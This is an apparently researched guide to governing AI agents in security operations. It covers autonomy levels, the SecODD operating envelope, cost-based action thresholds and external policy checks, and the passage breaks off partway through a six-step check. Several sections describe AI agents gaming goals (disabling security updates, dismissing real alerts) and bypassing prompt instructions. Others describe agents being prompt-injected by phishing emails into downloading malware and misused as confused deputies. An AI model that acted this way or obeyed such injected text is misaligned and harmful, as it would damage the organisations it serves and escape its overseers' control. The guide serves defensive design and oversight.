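# Rules for AI agents in security operations: action limits, rollback, logging and shutdown

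## What is AI-enabled security automation, and why does it need its own rules?

AI-enabled security automation is the use of software built on AI models to investigate signs of a cyber attack and act against it. This happens in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that detect and respond to attacks on an organisation's computers. SOCs have automated parts of this work for years with playbooks, which are written or programmed steps for responding to one kind of security event. With an AI security agent, a model instead chooses the steps as the event unfolds. The agent carries them out using tools that can cut a computer off from the network, disable an account, block traffic or delete messages from mailboxes. These actions stop the organisation's own work if they are used against the wrong target, so someone has to decide in advance what the agent may do and how people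 can trace and undo its actions or halt it.

### One alert, from detection to recovery

Suppose a laptop in an accounts department connects at two in the morning to a server on a list of addresses that attackers are known to use. Security software on the laptop checks the address against the list and raises an alert. Much SOC work begins this way. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that alerts from such endpoint software trigger a response in 86% of SOCs. Detection is much the same with a playbook or an agent, since a fixed rule can start either. For example, SentinelOne's agent, Purple AI, begins an investigation by itself when an event crosses a threshold the customer has set, according to SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne turns Purple AI loose to investigate threats on its own* (2026).

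The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the alert needs attention and how soon. A playbook looks up the reputation of the address, gets the laptop's owner and importance from an inventory, adds up a score and opens a ticket. An agent can do the same lookups and others that nobody programmed for this alert, such as searching for other computers that contacted the server that week.

The two methods differ during investigation. The playbook runs a fixed list of queries (which program opened the connection, who was logged on) and attaches the results to the ticket for an analyst. Suppose the program is a script that arrived with an emailed invoice. If the playbook's author did not foresee email as the origin, the playbook has no branch for it and the case waits for a person. An agent can search the mail system, find the same invoice in two other mailboxes, and look for logins to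 those accounts from unfamiliar places. According to a SecurityWeek explanation of SentinelOne's product, defenders often know which types of operation a case will need, but not "how many and in what order".

For containment, the playbook applies a rule such as "if the score exceeds 80 and the device is not a server, isolate it". Isolation cuts the laptop's network connections, usually all except the one to the security team's console. The agent has more options. It could isolate the laptop, disable the two colleagues' accounts, delete the invoices, block the server, or do several of these in sequence, and it could act before it has finished investigating. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest about early measures such as stopping a user from opening more sessions. He reasoned that some organisations would rather take a reversible precaution than let a possible attack run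 unchecked.

Under a playbook, recovery may involve only resetting a password and releasing the laptop once an analyst closes the ticket. An agent could propose an order for rebuilding the affected systems and compare the restored laptop with a known good state. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's national cyber agency, includes both uses in its May 2026 guidance, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*. The guidance recommends human approval before destructive or irreversible changes, such as system restoration or data rollback.

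Now suppose the list was out of date, and the server belongs to the genuine supplier who sent the invoice. The playbook isolates one laptop, and will isolate every other laptop that contacts the address until someone corrects the list. That is a nuisance, but anyone who reads the playbook can find the cause. The agent may have built a coherent explanation on the same error, taken a colleague's login from a hotel as confirmation, disabled three accounts and deleted real invoices. Its ability to follow a trail across systems was useful in the first case, but here it enlarges the blast radius, meaning the range of systems and people affected by one wrong action or verdict.

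### What an agent consists of

The core of the system is a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. It cannot isolate a device on its own. Surrounding software gives it the alert and a description of the available tools, and the model produces a structured request, for example to isolate a particular device. The software turns that request into a command to the product that controls that device, then returns the result to the model, which produces the next request. This repeats until the model produces a verdict or reaches a limit.

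Tools are the operations the model can request. Some only search logs, while others make changes. Credentials are the keys or tokens that identify the agent to other systems, and the permissions attached to them limit what any request can do. Memory holds notes from earlier steps or cases, which the software copies back into the model's input. An integration is a standing connection between the agent and another system, such as the mail server or the directory of user accounts. Each integration has its own credentials and permissions.

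Purple AI combines these parts in one product. Techzine's *SentinelOne launches Purple AI Agentic Investigation for customers* describes how it uses Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and SentinelOne's own models, and draws on data from endpoints, identity systems, cloud services and third parties. Customers choose whether a verdict triggers an action or only sends a recommendation to an analyst. A SOC that buys such an agent depends on several model suppliers, and an update to one of their models may change the agent's behaviour even if the customer changes nothing.

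### The speed of attacks

The main reason to let software act is that attackers move quickly. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells detection and response products, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they compromised to a second, known as breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

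Once the attacker holds a second system, isolating the laptop no longer ends the attack. A SOC can lose much of the available time before anyone makes a decision. The PCQuest interview mentions systems that wait 15 minutes before sending their logs to the central log platform, which is half the average breakout time. At night, the alert may then sit in a queue.

In the 27-second case, by contrast, any procedure that waits for a person would have been too slow, and so would an agent that takes minutes to investigate, as SentinelOne says its own does. Only an automatic precaution triggered by the first evidence could have helped, and a simple playbook can take one. Speed is therefore a stronger argument for automation in general than for agents. The case for agents rests on alerts that need several steps of investigation and that no analyst reaches in time.

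CrowdStrike's figures also measure only attackers, and the company profits if customers find them alarming. To know how much an agent would help, an organisation needs to measure its own time from alert to containment.

### Why rules written for playbooks fall short

An organisation can govern a playbook much as it governs other software. Someone reads the steps, tries them on sample alerts and approves them, and the playbook then follows those steps. The same review gives much less assurance about an agent. Six national cyber agencies explain many of the reasons in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from May 2026.

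An agent chooses its actions at run time, so a reviewer cannot read the full sequence of steps in advance. The agencies warn that agents may combine tools in ways nobody anticipated, or meet the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. In a SOC, an agent told to reduce the number of open alerts could do so by dismissing alerts about real threats.

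Testing also gives less assurance about an agent than about a playbook. A playbook that isolates the right laptop in a test will do so again under the same conditions, but an agent may not. Identical prompts may lead to different actions. The agencies attribute this to randomness in the model's output, differences in the other text in its context, and changes in the environment. Testers therefore need to run each test repeatedly and measure how often the agent fails. Even an agent that rarely fails needs limits that hold whatever the model produces.

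Security agents also read text written by attackers, who choose file names, write phishing emails and type many of the commands that end up in logs. A model may treat such text as an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection. The agencies describe phishing emails with prompts that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. CrowdStrike reports malicious prompts in generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations, although that count is not specific to security agents. Other business software can often limit its exposure to untrusted text, but a security agent has to examine the attacker's text as evidence, so its owner has to plan for injections that succeed.

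An agent's permissions determine what it can do if it is deceived or mistaken. Playbooks often hold powerful credentials too, but their code uses them only in a few fixed ways, whereas an agent can use them in any way its tools allow. One result is the "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with few rights manipulates into doing what they could not do directly. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch on every computer and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Such misuse can also take longer to discover, because the log entries appear under a trusted identity and look legitimate.

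The agencies' scenarios are hypothetical, and the agencies don't say how often they expect them to occur. The scenarios give good reason to say that a review designed for playbooks leaves gaps, but they can't be used to estimate how often an agent in a SOC will fail in a way the review missed.

### How far deployment has gone

SentinelOne opened automatic investigations to all its customers in June 2026. By August, according to a company announcement carried by Help Net Security as *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, its Purple AI agent was handling more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, and more than a third of eligible customers had it running. The company also claimed that the agent investigates nearly three times as many alerts as analysts reach by hand. The announcement includes no count of the containment actions that followed and no error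 rate for the verdicts. SentinelOne still expected to make its new workflow features for automated response generally available later that quarter.

Sophos similarly claims that autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than half of all cases in its managed detection service, according to PCQuest. A closed case may involve no change to a customer's systems, so this figure does not measure autonomous containment either.

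In a 2026 survey of SOCs by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Crowley found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Another SANS survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), asked 536 practitioners about AI in security work. Incident investigation was the most common use, at 47%, and 39% used AI for automated incident response. The corresponding figures in the *SANS 2025 AI Survey* (SANS Institute, 2025) were 33% and 26%, though the wording of the questions may have changed. Only 7% of those who used AI said that it operated with very little oversight.

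Written rules lag behind this use. Bromiley reports that 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy. These tasks ranged from log analysis to writing training material, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how many SOCs run agents without rules. But a team with no policy on generative AI is unlikely to have careful rules about which accounts an agent may disable.

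The same respondents had reason to want such rules. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had misled them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. Only 17% formally tracked their AI's false-positive rate, and only 25% tracked the share of real threats it caught. Without these measurements, a team has little basis for deciding what an agent should do unsupervised.

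The survey should be read with some caution because every respondent's organisation was already using AI or planning to. The SANS Institute (2026) also lists 14 sponsors, including Microsoft, Google and several security vendors, and Bromiley works for a security company.

### The joint guidance of the six agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the May 2026 guidance with two United States agencies (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is advisory and covers all kinds of agents. The agencies sort the risks into five groups that are easy to apply to a SOC. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative and do not come from the guidance.

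| Risk group | What it covers | Possible form in a SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Excessive access, stolen or impersonated agent identities | An agent that only needs to read mail can also delete it |
| Design and configuration | Insecure set-up, outdated permission checks, poor separation between systems | The agent still acts on an approval that an administrator has withdrawn |
| Behaviour | Misread goals, unexpected or deceptive conduct, manipulation by attackers | Text in a phishing email leads the agent to close the alert about that email |
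| Structural | Failures that spread through connected agents, tools and suppliers | One agent's false verdict prompts another to disable accounts |
| Accountability | Opaque decisions and fragmented records | Nobody can establish why the agent isolated a server |

The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains.

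This advice is harder to apply in a SOC than in an office that uses an agent to schedule meetings. Neither isolating a finance director's laptop on the last day of the quarter nor leaving it connected with an attacker on it is low-risk. A delay that would make another department somewhat less efficient may, in a SOC, let the attacker reach a second system. Read strictly, the restriction to low-risk tasks would rule out much of containment.

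The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* allows more autonomy. It expects AI to run several response playbooks in parallel at machine speed, with humans overseeing high-impact decisions, and would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. The two documents are compatible if risk is assessed for each action and its target rather than for security response as a whole. An agent could then isolate an ordinary laptop by itself, because an analyst can reconnect it, but a person would decide whether to isolate the finance director's laptop or the payroll server.

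## Which actions may an agent take without asking?

An organisation has to decide this for each action rather than choose one setting for the whole agent, because an agent that can safely search a log may also be able to lock everyone out of their email. The target matters too, since isolating the server that takes customers' orders is much more serious than isolating a spare laptop. Published schemes mostly decide using some mixture of five tests: reversibility, blast radius, the importance of the asset, the sensitivity of the data and the strength of the evidence.

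### Five tests for an action

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which proposes limits on AI systems that write, defend and test software, calls reversibility the most important criterion because an error that people can undo does limited harm. They also have to undo it before the harm spreads. An analyst can reconnect an isolated server in seconds, but the orders it missed in the meantime are lost. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on agents in regulated settings, treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, which depends on how the tool works and what a rollback requires in practice. A manager's approval therefore doesn't make a permanent deletion recoverable.

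*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a research design for a SOC agent, classifies every countermeasure as reversible or irreversible and lets the agent take only the reversible ones without asking. Isolating an email or cutting a live session counts as reversible, while wiping data or destroying a credential does not. These categories are less useful than a record of how long restoration takes and what the organisation loses in the meantime. A user whose session the agent cuts can log in again but may have lost an hour of unsaved work, and an administrator can replace a destroyed credential within minutes.

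An action's blast radius depends on the number of targets and on what relies on them. *SENTINEL-RL* gives the example of quarantining the only active DNS server, the machine that translates names into network addresses. The command targets one computer, but nearly everyone in the organisation loses service. Isolating one laptop by mistake is a nuisance, but an agent that repeats the mistake on 400 laptops stops the office from working.

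A machine can be vital to the person using it even if no other system depends on it, so an asset's importance should be judged separately from its dependencies. Importance also changes over time. A payroll server, for example, matters more on the day before payday. Someone should therefore be responsible for keeping each label such as "critical" up to date.

Data sensitivity matters even when the agent changes nothing. An agent that searches every mailbox for a fraudulent invoice does not alter the mail, but it may pass medical notes and legal advice to the model, and possibly to the model's supplier.

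Strength of evidence is the hardest of the five to judge. Ghanem divides it into two questions. The first is whether a check that doesn't share the model's weaknesses can confirm the verdict. Matching a file to known malware is such a check because anyone can repeat it, but a model's opinion that an email sounds suspicious is not. The second question is whether an attacker can shape what the agent reads, which is nearly always possible in a SOC.

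Ghanem also considers urgency, which he defines as the time available for a decision relative to the time a competent person needs to review it. If an attack will spread before anyone can review the case, nobody can approve each action, so the organisation must either authorise the action in advance or prevent the agent from taking it. His rule lets an agent act within preset limits when an action is urgent and either easy to reverse or independently verifiable. However, his own definition of those limits admits only reversible actions, so it excludes urgent, irreversible actions that the rule would allow if they had a good independent check. The definition is the safer guide for a SOC, because the independent checks he relies on most, such as formal proofs and software tests, can show that a patch works but seldom establish whether a login belongs to an intruder.

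### Zeltser's classes and levels

Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist known for his malware-analysis tools, offers a simpler place to start. His Security Autonomy Matrix, which he summarised for the SANS Institute, is a table with one row for each security workflow in which an agent's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. Within each row he sorts the agent's actions into five classes:

- Read: the agent looks at data. A wrong read changes nothing but may expose the data.
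- Write: the agent changes something, such as the status of an account. People can often recover from a wrong write, at a cost.
- Send: the agent communicates with someone. Nobody can unsend a message.
- Spend: the agent commits money or other resources, perhaps before anyone notices.
- Delete: the agent removes something, possibly for good.

Each class then gets one of five levels of autonomy. At Manual, a person does all the work. At Advisory, the agent recommends an action and a person carries it out. At Supervised, the agent acts only after a person approves. At Conditional, it acts alone within set limits, and people handle the exceptions. At Independent, it acts alone and people audit the results afterwards. Zeltser considers the step from Supervised to Conditional the biggest jump in authority, because the agent no longer needs a person to approve each action.

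In one example, an agent that removes phishing emails may read every mailbox without asking, but a person approves each deletion. The team can often give the agent more freedom by changing the tool. If the agent instead moves messages to a quarantine, where an administrator can restore them, it can handle routine removals without approval.

The classes are easy to explain to managers and translate fairly directly into permissions, but they are coarse. Isolating a laptop and isolating the payroll server are both writes, so a level for "write" is safe only if its limits specify the targets.

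### Eleven common actions

The table below applies the five tests and Zeltser's classes to actions a SOC agent might take. The defaults are illustrative judgements for an ordinary company. A hospital or power station would set several of them differently.

| Action | Class | Cost of a mistake | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the reputation of an address | Read | Almost nothing | Act alone |
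| Search mailboxes for a suspicious invoice | Read | Exposure of private mail | Act alone, in the mailboxes the case requires |
| Upload a suspicious file to an outside scanning service | Send | Nobody can recall a confidential file | Ask first |
| Rent cloud capacity to examine copies of disks | Spend | Wasted money | Act alone below a fixed sum |
| Move a message to quarantine | Delete, with a saved copy | A delayed message, if someone notices before the copy expires | Act alone |
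| Delete a message permanently | Delete | Loss of genuine mail and of evidence | Ask first |
| Block an outside address for one hour | Write | Lost contact with a supplier, or with several that share the address | Act alone, with automatic expiry |
| Isolate an ordinary laptop | Write | One person stops work until an analyst releases it | Act alone, up to a fixed number of laptops |
| Disable an ordinary user's account | Write | One person loses mail, files and linked services | Act alone on strong evidence |
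| Isolate a production server | Write | A service stops, and lost business doesn't return | Ask first, unless the team has tested automatic restoration |
| Revoke every credential in the organisation | Delete | Everyone loses access, including the people who would repair the damage | Unavailable to the agent |

Two of these defaults follow Ghanem. He would let an agent block a traffic source without asking if the block expires automatically, and isolate a production machine without asking only if the organisation has tested automatic restoration.

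*AgentSOC* (2026), another research design, sorts actions during an incident instead of using a fixed table. Its software compares the projected business impact of each proposed playbook with set thresholds, sends high-impact playbooks to analysts and lets the others proceed. This can account for circumstances that a table can't, but the impact estimate may contain the same error as the verdict. An agent that mistakes the order server for a test machine will also conclude that isolating it would be harmless. The importance of each asset should therefore come from an inventory that people maintain. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies also recommends that system designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval.

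### SecODD and the operating envelope

A table of actions says little about timing. Isolating a server that shows signs of ransomware may be right on most days and badly wrong during planned maintenance. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, deal with this by borrowing an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as certain roads and weather, in which it may drive itself. Their framework defines a similar domain for security agents, the Security Operational Design Domain. It is an operating envelope with four dimensions:

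envelope ⊆ A × T × D × P

The envelope is the set of combinations of asset class, time window, data-sensitivity level and response that the organisation authorises. It is a subset of A × T × D × P, which contains every possible combination, where *A* is the set of asset classes, *T* the time windows, *D* the data-sensitivity levels and *P* the possible responses. With three asset classes, two time windows, two data levels and four responses, there are 48 combinations (3 × 2 × 2 × 4), and the organisation permits or forbids each one.

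Unlike four separate lists, this approach lets permission depend on the combination. Suppose an organisation wants its agent to isolate laptops at any hour but test servers only at night. Separate lists of permitted assets, times and responses can't express this, because they would have to include "test servers", "daytime" and "isolate", which would also let the agent isolate test servers during the day.

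The authors' worked example doesn't use this freedom. It gives each dimension its own list of permitted and forbidden values:

| Dimension | Permitted | Forbidden or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production devices, test identities | Production access roles, customer-facing services |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved periods with few changes | Maintenance, migration, deployment, change freezes |
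| Data | Public, internal, low sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation, change policy across several organisations |

An agent needs approval from two people to isolate a restricted asset or revoke its access, and explicit authorisation in advance to work on sensitive data. If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the agent may only make recommendations.

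A fixed envelope could leave the agent unable to respond to a severe attack, so Kang and colleagues add a condition, Φ(ω, c), that can temporarily extend it. Here ω is a combination of asset, time, data and response, and c is the context the system can observe, such as the incident's severity. In their example, a high-severity sign of ransomware together with a fresh attestation (recent proof that a system is in its expected state) may allow the agent to isolate a production asset that the envelope normally protects. The notation needs a small correction because it applies Φ only to combinations already inside the envelope, while the example concerns one outside it.

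The larger problem is that the extension gives the agent more power when something looks alarming. An attacker who can produce alarming signals may be able to use the agent to shut down a production service. The organisation should therefore take at least part of the context from a source that neither the attacker nor the agent can alter.

The framework also places the agent in one of four control states:

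- *s₀*, Advisory: the agent proposes an action and a person decides.
- *s₁*, Reversible Automated: the agent acts alone, provided that people can reverse the action within a set time.
- *s₂*, High-Impact Automated: the agent takes serious actions that the organisation has authorised in advance, and a review must follow.
- *s₃*, Halt: the operator suspends the agent and cuts its authority to a minimum.

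Alarms, human overrides and failed software updates can move the agent from one state to another. The first three states also determine the organisation's obligations. An advisory agent needs only ordinary AI governance, an agent in *s₁* needs logging, override and rollback controls, and an agent in *s₂* also needs formal authorisation and independent validation. An organisation needs both the envelope, which defines which actions are permissible, and the state, which determines how much human involvement each action requires.

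### Scenario A: a migration that looks like ransomware

Kang and colleagues test the framework on two invented failures. In Scenario A, an organisation has approved a bulk migration of files. An agent working in *s₁* notices a critical application server renaming files in bulk, as ransomware does when it encrypts a disk. The agent isolates the server from the network, ends its sessions and freezes a service principal, which is an account that software uses to log in to other software. This interrupts a service that customers are using.

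The paper then audits the incident in five steps. It identifies the agent's control state, checks the action against the envelope, reviews the evidence, checks the safeguards and proposes remedies. The action fails the envelope check because the declared envelope didn't include the migration window and the agent had no information about the change. The other checks pass because at least 95% of the required records are available, people could have overridden the agent within the time limit, and the rollback works.

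Much of the responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the agent, because it had not connected the agent to its record of planned changes. The supplier shares some of it for failing to test how sensitive the product was to drift in its data feeds, and so does the infrastructure provider, for the delivery of its logs. A formula structures this part of the audit:

L = α × [action outside the envelope] + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × [safeguards violated]

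Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. P_int is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden the agent in time, and policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. A higher L means more of the accountability lies with the deploying organisation, but L is not intended for calculating damages. In Scenario A, the α term accounts for most of the score.

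They propose three remedies. The agent should fall back to *s₀* whenever information about planned changes is missing. It should require two independent signs of ransomware before it contains anything. It should lose its authority to act alone if it repeatedly raises false alarms about the same class of critical asset.

The fallback to *s₀* would have prevented this incident, because a person would have had to approve the isolation. Requiring two signs of ransomware might not have prevented it, because a migration can rename thousands of files, fill the disk with new data and change file formats all at once, so the same harmless job could trigger both detectors. The change calendar is better evidence than a second detector because it comes from a different source. The extension condition should include the calendar too. The agent saw what looked like a severe sign of ransomware on a production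 server, so with a fresh attestation, the paper's example of Φ might have authorised the isolation that caused the outage.

The grading of the scenario is also open to doubt. Kang and colleagues place the agent in *s₁*, but it froze a service principal on a critical workload, which is their own example of an *s₂* action. Under *s₂*, the framework requires two people to approve actions that affect identities or customer-facing systems. They mention no such approval in the scenario, so the human-oversight check would probably have failed as well. When an agent takes several steps together, the organisation should grade the whole sequence by its most serious step.

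Scenario B supports the last row of the table of common actions. Maintenance causes a clock to drift, so one-time login codes stop working. An agent with too much authority mistakes the failed logins for an attack and revokes credentials throughout the organisation. The paper recommends removing that power from the agent by default and using narrower responses, such as slowing login attempts, asking for further proof of identity or blocking only the source of the failures.

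The passes and failures in this evaluation come from applying the framework's logic to invented facts, not from measurements in a working SOC. Thresholds such as 95% complete records are defaults that operators can change. The scenarios make a good case that an agent needs to know about planned changes, but they provide no evidence that organisations using SecODD suffer fewer wrong containments.

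### How strong must the evidence be?

The limits on an agent's actions can permit an action without setting how sure the agent should be before taking it. Comparing the harm from acting wrongly with the harm from failing to act gives a first answer.

Let *p* be the probability that an alert reflects a real attack. The agent can act at once or wait for a person. If it acts and there is no attack, the organisation pays C_wrong, the cost of an unnecessary interruption. If it waits and the attack is real, the organisation pays C_delay, the extra damage done during the wait. For simplicity, suppose that acting against a real attack and waiting during a false alarm cost nothing extra. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) × C_wrong, and the expected cost of waiting is p × C_delay. Acting is cheaper when:

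(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_delay

Adding p × C_wrong to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

act if p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_delay)

The costs in the next table are invented. One unit is the cost of isolating an ordinary laptop by mistake.

| Target | C_wrong | C_delay | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | 1 | 20 | 1/21, about 5% |
| Production server | 50 | 20 | 50/70, about 71% |

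If an alert has a 30% chance of being real, the expected loss on the laptop is 0.7 units from acting and 6 from waiting, so the agent should isolate the laptop. On the server, the expected loss is 35 units from acting and still 6 from waiting, so the agent should call someone. The same evidence justifies opposite decisions, which is a good reason not to give an agent one confidence threshold for everything.

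The threshold also depends on staffing. If an analyst can respond within two minutes during the day, C_delay for the laptop might fall from 20 to 2, which would raise the threshold to 33%. At night, with nobody on duty until morning, the threshold would be far lower. An organisation could therefore reasonably let its agent do more alone at night than during the day, though this may make managers uneasy.

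A gentler action can also lower the threshold. Suppose that blocking only the server's outgoing traffic would do 5 units of harm if done by mistake, and would prevent the same 20 units of damage. The threshold would then fall from 71% to 20%. If the block prevented only half the damage, the threshold would be 33%. It therefore makes sense to look for a less disruptive containment step before debating whether the agent may take a more disruptive one.

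With a 5% threshold, about 19 in 20 isolations for alerts just above it would hit innocent users. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI practice at the company Dariel, suggested to IT-Online that an organisation might accept one or two per cent of automatic actions being false positives that someone has to reverse by hand. Applied to each alert separately, a 2% limit would require 98% certainty, and the cost rule gives that threshold only if a wrong action does 49 times as much harm as a delay. His figure covers all automatic actions together, including many with overwhelming evidence, so it doesn't directly conflict with the 5% threshold. But if an organisation applied the 5% threshold literally, its staff might demand that someone turn the agent off.

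### Where the cost rule fails

The rule assumes that *p* is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the alerts rated at 70% turn out to be real. A language model can write "90% confident" without a track record to support that figure. According to joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, developers typically train models to produce output that people rate highly, rather than to recognise when a question is outside their knowledge.

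Small changes in the input can alter a verdict too. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ullah and colleagues in which eight models judged whether pieces of code were vulnerable. Trivial renaming reversed GPT-4's answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions reversed it in about one in four. These rates are weak evidence about a current SOC agent, because GPT-4 is an old model and judging code differs from judging alerts. But an organisation could test its own agent the same way, by changing details that shouldn't matter and checking whether the verdict changes.

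Poor calibration does more harm when the threshold is high. Suppose the agent reports 90% for a server alert, but only half of such alerts are real. The agent would act under the rule, since 90% exceeds 71%, but acting has an expected loss of 25 units and waiting only 10. On the laptop, an error of the same size would make no difference, because both 90% and 50% are far above the 5% threshold. So a team can tolerate a rather unreliable agent on laptops, but an agent needs a measured record of calibration before it isolates servers without asking. That record will take longer to build because server attacks are rarer.

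The best estimate of *p* is the share of the team's past alerts of this kind that were real. Someone has to investigate the closed cases to find that share. If the agent isolates a laptop, declares the threat contained and closes the ticket, the team doesn't learn whether there was an attack. Past frequencies also become unreliable once attackers learn the threshold and trigger alerts on purpose, either to disguise a real intrusion or to make the agent shut something down.

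Expected cost is less suitable for judging harm that nobody can undo, because it treats a small chance of a disaster like a series of small losses with the same average. That is reasonable when the organisation can absorb each loss and learn from it, but a wrong permanent deletion may destroy the only copy of a contract or the only evidence of how an intruder got in. If the estimate of C_wrong was too low, correcting it later will not undo the harm. Waiting usually leaves the option to act later, but an attacker may use the delay to copy data that nobody can retrieve.

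The rule also treats each decision separately. If a faulty list of malicious addresses triggers 400 laptop isolations, each may pass the 5% test even though together they stop the company's work. The faulty list makes all 400 probabilities wrong, and the combined disruption is probably greater than that of 400 separate interruptions. The rule should therefore be paired with a limit on the number of automatic actions, and irreversible actions should require approval however confident the agent is.

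### The dispute over low-risk use

The joint guidance from six agencies recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude them from much of this work. It also recommends oversight mechanisms to prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into higher-risk work by itself. High-impact actions should need approval in advance, including system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records, where errors have serious consequences.

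Supporters of automatic containment think such caution can defeat the purpose of the technology. Slankamenac argues that early detection achieves little if the response then waits for human approval. He would let an agent isolate a single laptop or block a known malicious domain within seconds when the evidence is clear, and would narrow its authority as actions become harder to reverse, spread further or change who has access to what. Ghanem adds that people who must approve many actions one at a time tend to become complacent, so their approvals may offer little protection. He proposes that a named person authorise a class of reversible actions in advance. The agent would have to wait for approval before taking any other action, even an urgent one.

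Blackpoint Cyber already sells an agent that contains compromised Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts by itself, in under two minutes on average and in as little as 21 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* (2026). The company says the agent acts only on high-confidence threats. The speed figures are the vendor's claims and don't measure how many legitimate users the agent has locked out.

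The Australian Signals Directorate takes an intermediate position in its own guidance on cyber defence. It limits autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible, but in the same list it recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a laptop changes its state. If a person must approve every such change at the time, an agent may do little more than read, and requiring its autonomous actions to be reversible has little point. The two recommendations are consistent if a person can approve a defined class of small changes in advance. That reading also fits the directorate's expectation that AI will run response playbooks at machine speed. But "human-in-the-loop" usually means approval of each action, so a strict auditor might not accept advance approval.

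With that reading, the positions agree on more than their wording suggests. The directorate's three conditions would allow an agent to isolate up to five ordinary laptops, for an hour each, after a match with known malware, and so would Slankamenac and Ghanem. The joint guidance could allow it too, if "low-risk" describes the task with its limits in place, since the guidance tells organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. None of them would let an agent act alone to revoke every credential in the organisation.

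The "non-sensitive" half of the advice is harder to follow. To find out how an intruder got in, an agent often has to read emails, login records and files, many of which contain personal or confidential information. A SOC can limit which data the agent sees, but it can't make a serious investigation non-sensitive. Taken literally, this half excludes even read-only agents, so an organisation that uses an agent for real investigations has to acknowledge that it is departing from the advice.

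The sources disagree about cases in the middle. Suppose an administrator's account logs in from an unfamiliar country at three in the morning and begins creating new accounts. Disabling it is technically reversible, and a twenty-minute delay could give an attacker control of the network. But if the administrator is travelling and repairing an outage, disabling the account will prolong the outage. The joint guidance points towards requiring human approval, as does Slankamenac's principle, because the action changes who has access to an important system. Blackpoint's approach favours immediate containment. Aaron Bugal of Sophos, interviewed in PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, would let some decisions run under supervision, provided that a person can interrupt or redirect any action that could affect essential systems. In this example, someone would have to be awake at three in the morning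 to do that.

Choosing between these answers requires figures on how often agents wrongly disable an administrator's account and how much damage attackers do while a team waits for approval. Until an organisation has its own figures, the cautious course is to let the agent contain ordinary laptops and accounts within fixed limits, and to pay someone to be on call to decide on actions affecting administrator accounts and servers.

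## How are the limits enforced if the agent is wrong or manipulated?

A control outside the model has to be able to block actions that break the organisation's limits. The organisation could write those limits into the agent's prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each case, and the model may usually follow a rule such as "Never isolate a server without approval". But the model can misread evidence, and attackers try to deceive it, so a limit that depends on the model is likely to fail when the organisation needs it most.

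### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

A model receives its instructions and the evidence together as text. An instruction makes some outputs less likely, but the model can still use the tool. If it requests that the payroll server be isolated and the agent's credential permits it, the server is isolated. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. An agent can also break an instruction by mistake, for example by isolating the payroll server because it misidentified it as a test laptop.

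Such instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of bad requests that other controls have to stop. The organisation can test whether a limit is enforced by assuming that the model makes the worst request its tools allow and identifying the component that would block it. If no component would block the request, the limit is written down but not enforced.

### One request through an external check

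An external check is software that receives each of the agent's requests before any security product does. The joint guidance recommends a central policy decision point that verifies identity and permission for every request. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) specifies such a check in detail. Like the admission controller in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, it inspects each request before anything changes.

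Suppose an agent wants to isolate LT-114, a laptop in the accounts department. A full check has six steps:

1. Identity: the agent signs the request with its own cryptographic key. The check looks for the key in a register of approved agents and refuses the request if it isn't there.
2. Tool and parameters: the request names one tool, one computer, a duration and a case number. The check rejects anything missing or unexpected, such as a pattern that would match every computer.
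3. Context: the check finds LT-114 in the asset inventory, looks for planned work on it, confirms the malware match in the endpoint product's own records and counts recent isolations. It doesn't rely on the agent's description for any of this.
4. Decision: the policy gives one of three results, which are to allow the action, refuse it or ask a person.
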